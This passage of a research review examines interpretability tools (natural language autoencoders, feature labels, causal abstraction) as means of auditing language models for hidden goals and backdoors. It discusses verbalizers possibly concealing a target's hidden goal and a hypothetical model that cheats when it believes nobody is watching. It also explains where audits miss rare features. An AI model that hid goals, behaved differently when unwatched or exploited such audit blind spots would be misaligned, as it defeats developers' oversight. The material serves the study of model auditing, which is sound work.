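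A related fear is that the verbalizer and the reconstructor have developed a private code, so that the text carries information the reconstructor can use but human readers can't see. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only a little. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the explanations and also found little loss. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) suggests scoring each explanation with a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer as a further check.

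A verbalizer built from a copy of the target might also conceal any hidden goal that the target conceals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that training rewards the verbalizer for putting as much of the activation as possible into words, so its reports may be honest even where the target would lie. This argument is reasonable for anything that makes up a large part of the activation, but much weaker for something small. At an FVE of 0.7, the verbalizer already leaves out 30% of the variance, and if mentioning a hidden goal would raise the FVE by only 0.001, training would barely reward mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers used an NLA built from a model with a hidden goal, and it helped an auditing agent find that goal in some runs, but researchers had planted the goal, and the model had not been trained to fool an NLA.

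A copy might also be unable to put some things into words. A model with a planted backdoor, for example, may not be able to name the trigger. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can describe one small set of its internal representations much better than the rest. Whether models can introspect at all is still in dispute. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year of experiments and calls the results "fairly messy". These findings don't carry over directly to a verbalizer, which has had a lot of training that an ordinary model lacks, but they are a reason not to assume that a copy of the target can read the target's internals accurately.

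Using a different model as the reader would avoid inheriting the target's goals. The usual objection is that a model is best placed to interpret its own concepts, and Barez cites evidence that models trained to explain their own computations do so better than other models. But in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a reader built from the small model Qwen3-4B did better on larger models' activations than verbalizers built from those larger models. If this result holds up, auditors could have several unrelated models read the same activation and look more closely wherever the accounts differ. Agreement would be reassuring only if the readers were trained on different material, since readers trained on the same summaries would probably make the same mistakes.

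The most convincing reply to the regress is that the last check doesn't have to be another reader. In the Russian case it was the training data. It can also be an experiment on the target. When Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had to supply the second, the explanations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits in the explanation with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the target's activation:

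Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time. Adding anything related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, so a second test used an edit that did not name the answer. The prompt asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it give odd numbers much more often. The behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem reproducible on Anthropic's public service.

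Each experiment of this kind tests one claim, but an NLA produces many. It generates around 500 tokens about every activation, so explaining each token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 250 hours to read them. In practice, another AI system would have to search and summarise the explanations and choose which claims to test, and an auditor would never see a true claim that this system left out.

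## The view that explanations of parts do not add up

If all of those explanations were true and an auditor had time to read them, the auditor would know what each feature responds to and what each activation represents, but might still be unable to say what the model believes, wants or plans. Some people expect this because they worry about how the parts combine, some because they think the whole is too complex for anyone to grasp, and others because they doubt that a true description of a part explains anything.

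### Harmless parts in a harmful combination

Neel Nanda worries about what Cammarata's readable neurons might do in combination. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example's silliness helps make the point, because nobody who read the two labels would think to combine them.

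A network can do this with very ordinary parts. To illustrate with invented numbers, let a and b be the strengths of two features, each 0 when off and 1 when on, and let a neuron in a later layer compute

max(0, a + b − 1.5)

The neuron's output is 0 with one feature on and 0.5 with both on. An auditor who turned on each feature separately would see no effect and wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Strong steering could lead to the opposite mistake. If the auditor raised a to 10, the neuron would reach 8.5 even with b off, and the auditor would attribute to pointed objects an effect they never produce alone.

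Checking every pair is out of the question. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, which make

34,000,000 × 33,999,999 / 2 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs

People would need about 4.8 billion person-years to read all the pairs at one minute each. Running an AI system over the pairs would cost about $116 billion, even at $0.0002 a pair, the price of the cheapest labels. That would still leave about 6.6 × 10²¹ groups of three.

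The size of these numbers alone is weak support for the argument. If the effects of features added up, an auditor could measure each one and sum them. The argument depends on features interacting, so that the joint effect of a pair differs from the sum of their separate effects. It is unclear how many of the 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs interact strongly.

Most of the pairs also never occur. Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet, and 300 features make 44,850 pairs. Ten million tokens would therefore contain about 450 billion pairs even if no pair repeated, which is less than 0.1% of the total. This helps only to a limited extent, for two reasons. First, a language model also combines information from different tokens, so the socks could appear in one paragraph and the pointed object in the next. Second, a hidden goal with an unusual trigger would probably involve a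 pair that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

The combination argument is much weaker when something has already gone wrong. Suppose the model has just done something harmful and 300 features were active at the decisive token. In the example above, removing either feature stops the later neuron from firing, so the auditor could find both by removing the 300 one at a time, without testing any pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, gives the standard terms for two separate tests. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if copying its activation into a run that otherwise lacks the relevant information makes the behaviour appear. Nanda's two neurons show why the tests are separate, since each neuron is necessary for the plan but neither is sufficient.

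Removal fails if the model has a backup, and works badly if thousands of parts each contribute a little. Some indirect evidence suggests that this isn't the usual situation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a basis for describing its computation as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they used this to trace circuits through the neurons. But a sparse description can still be incomplete. For example, Chen, He and Mesgarani's shortlists of 200 features explained only about half of a simple answer.

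### Too complex to hold in mind

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think that large models work mostly through many small contributions. Their article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes these models as complex systems, in which weak, nonlinear connections join huge numbers of components and the whole has properties that a few components would not show. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't explain many of their own choices. A driver often can't say why they took one parking space rather than the next, because too many small influences went into the decision.

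Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short description captured the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

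This argument is weaker than it seems. Much of a language model's size is presumably used to store things it has learned, such as the capitals of countries, and an account of how it looks up a capital needn't list them. So a short explanation of how a model works doesn't imply that the model could be much smaller, just as a short explanation of how a library arranges its books doesn't imply that it could do without most of its shelves.

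The harder point to answer is that a short account can leave out cases that matter for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule works, and that risks often arise in those cases. An auditor might truthfully report that a model helps with ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones, and this might hold in all but one conversation in a million. That report would be excellent for predicting the next conversation but could be useless for deciding whether the model has a hidden goal.

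People who hold this view also point to explanations that worked in one setting but not in another. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. On a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. The BERT case is about a wrong label. The Chinchilla case supports the argument better because the explanation was roughly right about the original task but didn't extend to a task that a person would call the same.

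In May 2025, the AI Frontiers essay called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which now looks too harsh. OpenAI has since traced emergent misalignment to a toxic persona, and Anthropic has found the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies. But neither result required understanding most of the model, so a defender of the essay could accept both and still make its argument about complexity.

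The comparison with weather is also an odd choice for a pessimist, because weather forecasts work. Meteorologists explain a storm in terms of pressure and temperature, each of which summarises an enormous number of molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise want researchers to begin with high-level patterns, using methods such as representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons at once. Nanda similarly describes mechanistic interpretability, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, as an attempt to be the biology of AI. He allows that models may be too complex for anyone ever to understand fully. Biology lacks the elegant laws of physics, but people can still do a great deal with it.

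Researchers who study models have one large advantage over these other sciences. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, since all three have many densely connected small variables, but notes that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly. Meteorologists cannot rerun a day's weather with a different air pressure. A higher-level account of a network still risks becoming what the paper calls a "just-so" story, which sounds right but has nothing to do with what happens inside the network.

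### Naming a state and explaining what it does

Šekrst and Geld think that natural language autoencoders invite stories of this kind. They divide an explanation into a clause that identifies a state and a clause that characterises it by telling the reader what the state does. In their example, an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the explanation describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words about "sorry" and "unfortunately" may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

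A description may be true and still explain nothing. When Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first gives a reader any information about those steps. A reconstructor that recovered just the idea of Texas would do equally well with either description.

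An experiment persuades Šekrst and Geld that the Texas state contributed to the answer. Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph to trace the model's route to its answer, then suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way, so the experiment could have exposed a wrong explanation, which reconstruction cannot do.

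Supporters of these autoencoders can point to the experiment in which deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what a state was doing. Detection scores for feature labels do not test such claims either.

Interventions also leave some doubt about what an internal state is. Šekrst and Geld accept that, in the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty", the steered state influenced whether Claude picked an odd or an even number. But the state might have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or just a disposition to produce even numbers, and the steering would have worked in all three cases. They raise the same doubt about evaluation awareness, because a state that represented artificial-looking prompts would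 have risen and fallen in Anthropic's checks just as a belief about being tested would.

More experiments could distinguish some of these possibilities. If the state is a belief that even numbers earn a reward, changing it should also change the model's answer when asked which numbers earn one. If the prompt tells the model to avoid rewards, the same change should push its choice in the opposite direction. We would expect neither effect if the state were only a disposition towards even numbers. Beliefs seem to differ from dispositions partly in how many other things depend on them, so we can't expect a single experiment on a single state to find a belief.

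Šekrst and Geld are more pessimistic about hidden goals. The researchers who developed the method advise users to treat explanations as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that no other means are available where they matter, because nobody knows the true goals of a model in ordinary use. This seems too strong, as their own proposal suggests. They recommend editing the clause about what a state does and steering the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rabbits and mice. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the clause remains unverified. If it does, researchers can see whether the model behaves as they would expect if the clause were true. They can form that expectation without already knowing the goal, although they would need known goals to measure how often the procedure gets the right answer.

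### What adding up would mean

The tests so far take one state at a time. Causal abstraction is a theory of when several such findings amount to a correct account of the whole computation. The account consists of a few high-level variables and rules for how they affect one another. Researchers assign each variable its own group of parts in the network, with no overlap between groups, and place everything else in a leftover group that the account ignores. They also need a translation from the numbers in each group to the values of its variable. The account holds if

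translation of (network after an intervention) = account after the matching intervention

In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of the network's activations with those from a run on another input, the source. Then they check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed account has two intermediate variables:

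S = x + y
W = z
output = S + W

Researchers suspect that the network stores S at one location and W at another. They take (1, 2, 3) as the base, for which the network outputs 6, and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If they copy the activations at the location for S from the source run into the base run, the account predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If they copy those at the location for W, it predicts 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. If the network outputs 12 and 9, and its outputs also match the predictions for every other base and source, the account passes, and researchers can fairly say that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

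A second, invented network shows how the same account can fail. It also adds correctly every time and has a location that always contains x + y, but no later part of the network reads that location. Instead, the network computes y + z at the location where researchers expect to find W, and adds x at the end. Copying the supposed S leaves the output at 6 instead of the predicted 12. Copying the supposed W gives 1 + 11 = 12 instead of the predicted 9.

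The label "sum of the first two numbers" would be correct for the unused location on every input, and a probe could read the sum from it perfectly. All the local descriptions of this network could be accurate, but combining them in the obvious way would give a wrong account of how it adds.

The method can also be applied to real networks, though they are less tidy than either of these. In the same study, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences that combined "every", "some", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. On the hardest test, a network based on BERT was right 88% of the time, and an older design was right 46% of the time. The researchers tried many ways of matching the variables of a logical account to parts of each network. They found that the BERT-based network partly followed the account, but saw no sign that the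 older one did.

An account also has to be small to be useful. The network's full list of neurons and weights would pass the test trivially, since it is the network, but nobody would understand it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore requires an interpretation to be a causal graph "much smaller" than the graph of the model's own computation. At the other extreme, an account with only an input and an output can predict behaviour without describing the network's internals. Researchers can then test Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection by finding out how small an account can get before its predictions start to fail.

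### Accounts that hold only part of the time

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the account and the network give the same output. Even the adding network has a thousand possible inputs if each number is a single digit, and so a million pairs of base and source for S alone. A language model has far too many inputs to test them all. *PLOT* (2026) therefore warns that high accuracy supports an account on the tested pairs but does not establish that the account holds exactly.

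An average can also hide where an account fails. If an account predicts 95% of swaps correctly, its failures might be scattered at random or might all occur in conversations about shutting the model down. The score would be the same, but an auditor should care much more about the second case.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Puyin, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for telling these cases apart. Researchers divide the inputs into those where the account predicts swaps well and those where it doesn't, then look at what the inputs in each group have in common. This can reveal a distinction or an intermediate variable that the account lacks. It can also show that two partial accounts cover different inputs, so that researchers can combine them into a stronger one. In a toy logic task, repeating the procedure recovered the whole account from scratch. This is the most direct answer in the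 literature to the charge that local explanations don't add up, because it provides a way to combine them. However, recovering a small logical formula is much easier than recovering a model's plans.

The same approach could reduce the number of combinations to test. In an invented example, auditors think that a model cheats when it has the opportunity and believes nobody is watching. Their account has two variables, opportunity and being watched. They take a run in which the model has an opportunity, believes it is watched and behaves honestly, and replace its internal state for being watched with the state from a conversation in which it believes it is unwatched. If their account is right, the model will now cheat. Making the same replacement in a run without an opportunity should make no difference. The two variables have only four combinations to test, even if each variable is made up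 of thousands of features.

But the auditors had to think of the account first, and they would not have found it in a list of labels. The pointed objects and the socks could also be in the leftover group. The auditors would then see the account fail only if they happened to test an input on which those parts affected the output.

Many safety decisions need much less than this. A developer who finds that a model cheats more when it believes nobody is watching has reason to delay its release, even without knowing how the model writes poetry or why it cheats. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and say that safety can progress without mechanistic understanding if researchers change a model's representations directly and measure whether it complies with a safety objective. Their point about edge cases applies here too, since a model can comply in every case that researchers measure and fail to comply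 in another.

How much the explanations must account for together also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Šekrst and Geld would accept untested explanations as hints about where to look next, but would include a claim about what a state does in an audit record only after it had passed an intervention test. One well-tested link between a state and bad behaviour may be enough to justify delaying a release. A developer who wants to certify that a model has no hidden goal would also have to account for the leftover group.

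## Whether the labels are accurate enough to build on

An auditor who needs only one well-tested link between a feature and bad behaviour still has to find the feature. There are millions of features, so the auditor usually searches their labels. If many labels are wrong, the search will return harmless features and, more seriously, miss some that matter.

### What the scores measure

Most of what researchers know about label accuracy comes from automated scores. Detection tests whether a label predicts which excerpts activate a feature, while fuzzing and simulation test its predictions for individual tokens. The scores don't always agree. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so they recommend using more than one score.

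Their tests can make a label look more precise than it is, because half of the test excerpts activate the feature, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 in ordinary text. Suppose a scoring model classifies 90% of both kinds of excerpt correctly, for a detection score of 0.9. If it applied the same label to ordinary text, it would pick out about 10% of all excerpts, and only about one in 1,100 of those would activate the feature. An auditor couldn't tell from the score that the label seems to fit a thousand times too much text. Such a label is a poor guide to what the feature represents, even though an auditor can measure activity directly and doesn't need the label to predict it.

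All three scores also test only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. The encoder determines when that is, but the decoder determines what the feature adds to the activation, and later layers respond to what it adds. A label written from excerpts describes when the feature is active, and none of these scores checks it against what the decoder adds, so a label can predict a feature's activity well and still miss what the feature does.

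Some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of what activates it. Its detection score is 0.6, not much better than guessing.

They therefore introduced intervention scoring, which tests a label against what happens when researchers change the feature. The subject model writes one text normally and one with the feature changed. A second model then estimates how probable the label is, given each text:

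S = average of [log p(label | text with the feature changed) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the label is "reputation" and the changed text keeps mentioning people's reputations, the label becomes more probable and S is positive. A strong enough change can force the model to repeat the same few words, which makes any feature look easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between changes of equal strength. The team measures strength by how far a change shifts the model's next-word probabilities. The team also scored randomly assigned labels and features from an untrained autoencoder, and both scored lower than the real ones.

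Intervention scores and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation, so features that were hard to describe by the text that activates them were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. An auditor who discarded every feature with a low fuzzing score would lose some of the features whose effects are clearest.

### Labels that fail, and experts who score worse

In a project begun in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the first 50 features in a dictionary for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using the software from Paulo and colleagues. They compared each label by hand with one written by a person, and judged that 19 of the 50 (38%) failed at least one of five criteria, such as covering most of the feature's activity and being short enough to read.

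| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens ending in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words where 14 would have done |

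With only 50 features, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. Some of the four types of failure also matter more than others. An 89-word label wastes an auditor's time but doesn't mislead anyone, and only two labels were plainly false. The 14 labels in the first two rows are more worrying because they sound plausible but leave something out.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these failures. It could write new text to test a hypothesis, steer with the feature, score its own label and try again, and it cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. On 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and a score based on similarity of meaning, compared with 83.8% for the standard labels. The agent corrected some mistakes, such as a label about the word "on" for a feature that responds to nouns related to television. But it rarely steered,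 because steering didn't improve its scores, and in one case it reworded a label 45 times trying to gain two more percentage points.

To find out whether the agent labeled poorly or there was a limit to how well any labeler could score, the researchers asked interpretability experts to label the same 27 features with similar tools. The experts' labels scored 58.0% on detection, compared with 80.9% for the agent's labels and 85.1% for the standard ones. The experts' labels had the highest average score on only one feature.

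The experts are unlikely to have understood the features so much less well. For one feature, the standard label was just "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Excerpts that don't activate the feature would seldom contain either extra phrase, so adding the phrases should have lowered the score very little even if they were wrong. The scoring model probably misapplied the longer label. Another expert label scored 30.5%, well below the 50% an uninformative label would get, although it had seemed accurate when the researchers tested it by hand.

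Paulo and colleagues had found that labels written by people and by language models scored about equally well. The difference may be that experts in the later study tried to cover edge cases and effects on the output, which doesn't raise the scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne read their results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, because many can't be described cleanly in one sentence. The results seem to be better evidence that writing a label carefully lowers its score. If so, a developer who improves labels by maximising these scores may make them worse for an auditor. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and the standard method.

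Scores also depended on how much of a feature's activity came from a single word. The best label averaged 92% when one word accounted for at least half of the activity, and 77% when no word accounted for even a tenth. Each group had only five features. Still, a concept like deception can be expressed in almost any words, so the features that matter for safety may well be among the hardest to label.

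### High scores from random networks

Another way to test a score is to apply it where there is nothing interesting to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained dictionaries on the original and randomised models, sampled 100 features from each dictionary, and labelled and scored them in the same way.

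In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random models. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. In a further control, the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect a meaningless feature, but features can score well even in a model that has learned nothing.

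A random network can pass the test because it still treats the same word in roughly the same way each time. Its features tend to be active on one or a few words, which makes them easy to label. For example, one feature was active on "tasks", and its label was mostly about tasks and jobs. Some labels were wrong even in these simple cases. A feature whose top examples all contained "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, got a label about people or entities with authority over something.

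Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some widely spread features still had accurate labels. In the random models, the spread did not increase, and more widely spread features tended to have worse labels. The average score did not reflect this difference. Their result means that a developer can't cite a dictionary's high average score as evidence that the labels describe what the model has learned. It doesn't show that any particular label is wrong, and the researchers don't claim that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models.

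Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the model. In their main baseline, the decoder directions started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). On Gemma-2-2B, labels for this restricted dictionary scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal one.

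The two dictionaries also did about equally well on a causal test. The researchers replaced feature values for "Paris" with values from "Tokyo" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The restricted dictionary scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

The restricted dictionary is far from random, which makes these results less damning than they look. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with some concept the model has learned. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active, which is the only thing the label score measures.

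The stricter baselines scored lower. When the researchers fixed the decoder directions completely, the score on the causal test fell to around 0.6. When they instead fixed the encoder directions, so that chance largely determined which text activates each feature, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of the scores, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. The results support that more modest conclusion, since a milder but still serious restriction on the directions barely changed the scores.

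The paper's other experiment may matter more for finding hidden goals. It tested whether four kinds of sparse autoencoder could recover 3,200 known directions from artificial activations, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. But the best recovered only 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. Real activations have correlations that this data lacks, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, an autoencoder would probably miss a feature for a rarely used hidden goal, and no labelling method can label a feature that the autoencoder has missed.

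### What a feature does to the output

The obvious response is to label features by what they cause. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng read this directly from the model's weights, without any excerpts or labelling model. For feature i, they compute

tᵢ = normalise(dᵢ) × W_U

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and W_U is the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The result, tᵢ, estimates how much the feature directly raises or lowers each token's score. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B raises the scores of forms of "your" in several languages.

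In one study, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models met the criteria for favouring a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on thresholds the researchers chose, but they also tested the predictions by removing 100 such features per layer, each on the prompt where it was most active. They compared the effect with that of removing another feature of similar size from the same layer. Removing the feature with the coherent tokens had the larger effect on its top token in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model.

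Other features affect attention, the step in which a model decides which earlier tokens to take information from. When Liu and Deng removed features that their method picked out for this role, attention usually changed many times more than when they removed comparable features. A label that described only the topic of the text would leave this role out. Their method could also miss some features, such as one related to a plan that affects the output through many layers, because it covers only direct effects on the output and on the next layer's attention.

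*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage procedure for moving from a promising feature to a causal claim. Researchers state in advance what they expect, find candidate features, remove or change them to test their effect, repeat the tests on different text, and measure how often the features would raise false alarms or miss errors in use.

Munigety tried this on GPT-2 small with a task like the one Chen and colleagues used, in which one of two people gives the other an object and the model has to name the recipient. Some features were very active when a particular name was the right answer and barely active when it was the wrong one, so they could easily be labeled "Mary is the recipient" or something similar. The model's score for the right name was about 3.8 higher than its score for the wrong one, and removing one of these features reduced that gap by only 0.67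 on average.

With 15 of these features removed together, the model still got 98% of the sentences right. Munigety takes this as a sign that the model has other ways to find the answer. But each of the ten features the paper describes in detail is most strongly associated with a different name, and removing a feature hardly affected sentences about other names. Most of the 15 removals were therefore probably irrelevant to any one sentence. The small effect of removing a single feature is better evidence of such alternatives.

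In the same experiment, the features that distinguished most sharply between the right and wrong roles tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). This is only a hint, because with ten features a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. If the pattern holds more widely, auditors who start with the features that have the neatest labels may be starting with the least influential ones.

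Munigety also reworded the sentences. The features stayed nearly as active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and one feature's effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. So a label could correctly describe when a feature is active in both versions, while a causal test on the original sentences greatly overstated the feature's influence on the reworded ones. This is one researcher's work on a small model and a simple task, but checking the effect on reworded text is a sensible precaution for other models and tasks too.

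Causal tests also need a fair comparison. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), Luo, Liang and Xuan removed features related to refusal and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. They compared this with steering along a refusal direction found without a dictionary. In Gemma-2-9B, removing features seemed to change behaviour more than steering across all layers did, for the same total disturbance. But removing features did worse than steering when both methods acted on the same layer. Removing features had a large advantage in two other models, but it was compared only with steering across all layers.

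Strong interventions also produced incoherent text that an automated judge counted as unsafe. If an auditor removes a feature labelled "refusal" and the judge then counts more answers as harmful, the auditor would have to check that the answers make sense and that an equally large disturbance in the same layer doesn't have the same effect before trusting the label.

### One real feature in 380

Even quite accurate labels give a poor shortlist when the relevant features are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 34 million features are relevant to a safety question. An AI system reads every label, catches 90% of the relevant features and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 relevant features and about 34,000 irrelevant ones, so only about one flagged feature in 380 is relevant. For half of the flagged features to be relevant, the system could wrongly flag only about one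 irrelevant feature in 380,000.

A second test changes the odds according to this formula:

odds after = odds before × (share of real features that pass) / (share of harmless features that pass)

The odds start at 1 to 340,000. Reading the labels multiplies them by 0.9/0.001, or 900, which brings them to about 1 to 378. If the auditor then runs a causal test on every flagged feature, and 80% of the real ones and 1% of the harmless ones pass, passing the test multiplies the odds by another 80, to about 1 to 4.7.

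| Stage | Real features left | Harmless features left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 100 | about 34 million | 1 in 340,000 |
| After reading the labels | 90 | 34,000 | 1 in 380 |
| After an independent causal test | 72 | 340 | about 1 in 6 |
| After a causal test that repeats the labels' mistakes | 72 | 6,800 | about 1 in 95 |

The last row assumes that 20% of the harmless features pass because the two tests make some of the same mistakes, which could easily happen. A feature for crime fiction might get the label "deception" because its top excerpts are full of liars. If the auditor raises the feature, the model writes stories about liars, and a judge asked whether the text involves deception says yes. The causal test then supports the label, even though the feature may have nothing to do with whether the model itself deceives anyone. A better test would be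 to remove the feature, as with the false refund message, and have a judge who hasn't seen the label check whether the false answer goes away.

### Labels as leads

Much of this matters less in practice when a label only suggests what to test, because a wrong label then mostly wastes time. For example, OpenAI's finding about the toxic persona relied on steering, so a mistaken label wouldn't have invalidated it. In the illustration, the auditor would have to test 34,000 flagged features to find 90 relevant ones, but software can do most of that. At the prices Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their agent, investigating them all would cost about $13,000 to $58,000, while investigating the whole dictionary would cost a thousand times as much.

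This answer works for false flags but not for misses. In the illustration, the label search misses ten real features, and the causal test can't recover them because nobody runs it on features with harmless labels. The test also rejects 18 of the 90 real features that the search finds, so 28 of the 100 real features are lost.

The assumption that reading labels catches 90% may also be too high. Of the 50 labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked, 16 were wrong or left out something important, not counting those that were only hard to read. If labels on dangerous features were bad equally often, and every bad label made the search miss its feature, the search would find only 68 of the 100. Not every bad label would have that effect, but we can't assume that dangerous features have better labels than the rest.

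The labels are probably accurate enough to help an auditor decide what to test, if missing some features is acceptable, but they aren't accurate enough to justify setting aside millions of features because their labels look harmless. An auditor who already has a suspicious answer to explain can avoid some of this risk by using attribution before reading the labels.

### How to measure the misses

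The false-flag rate is fairly easy to measure. If important features are very rare, nearly every flag is false, so the rate is roughly the number of flags divided by the size of the dictionary. Measuring how many important features go unnoticed because they are mislabeled is much harder.

To measure this, researchers would have to choose the features before looking at the labels. They could collect 100 features whose removal clearly changes how often a model lies or breaks a rule, on new and reworded prompts, and compare each with an equally large disturbance in the same layer. They would then mix these features with thousands of others and give the flagging system only the labels. If it caught 90 of the 100, the true rate would probably be within about six percentage points of 90%. The test would replace the invented 90% with a measured figure, though it would miss features that matter only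 in combination.

A second experiment could test whether labels describe features' effects. A judge would read pairs of texts, one written with a feature and one without, and pick the feature's label from a list of ten, where the other nine belong to similar features. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Researchers should also test the judge with much simpler labels, such as the word on which each feature is most often active. If the full labels did no better, writing them for millions of features would be hard to justify.

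## Whether features can be grouped and summarised without losing what matters

Even if every label were accurate, nobody could read 34 million of them. An auditor would want something shorter, such as a few hundred groups of related features or a one-page summary of the whole dictionary. There are several ways to produce one, but all of them leave something out, and an auditor's main worry is that this could include a hidden goal.

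### Neighbours and clusters

Features can be grouped by decoder direction. Two features with nearly the same direction add nearly the same thing to an activation, so they probably have related meanings. Researchers usually compare directions using cosine similarity. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still.

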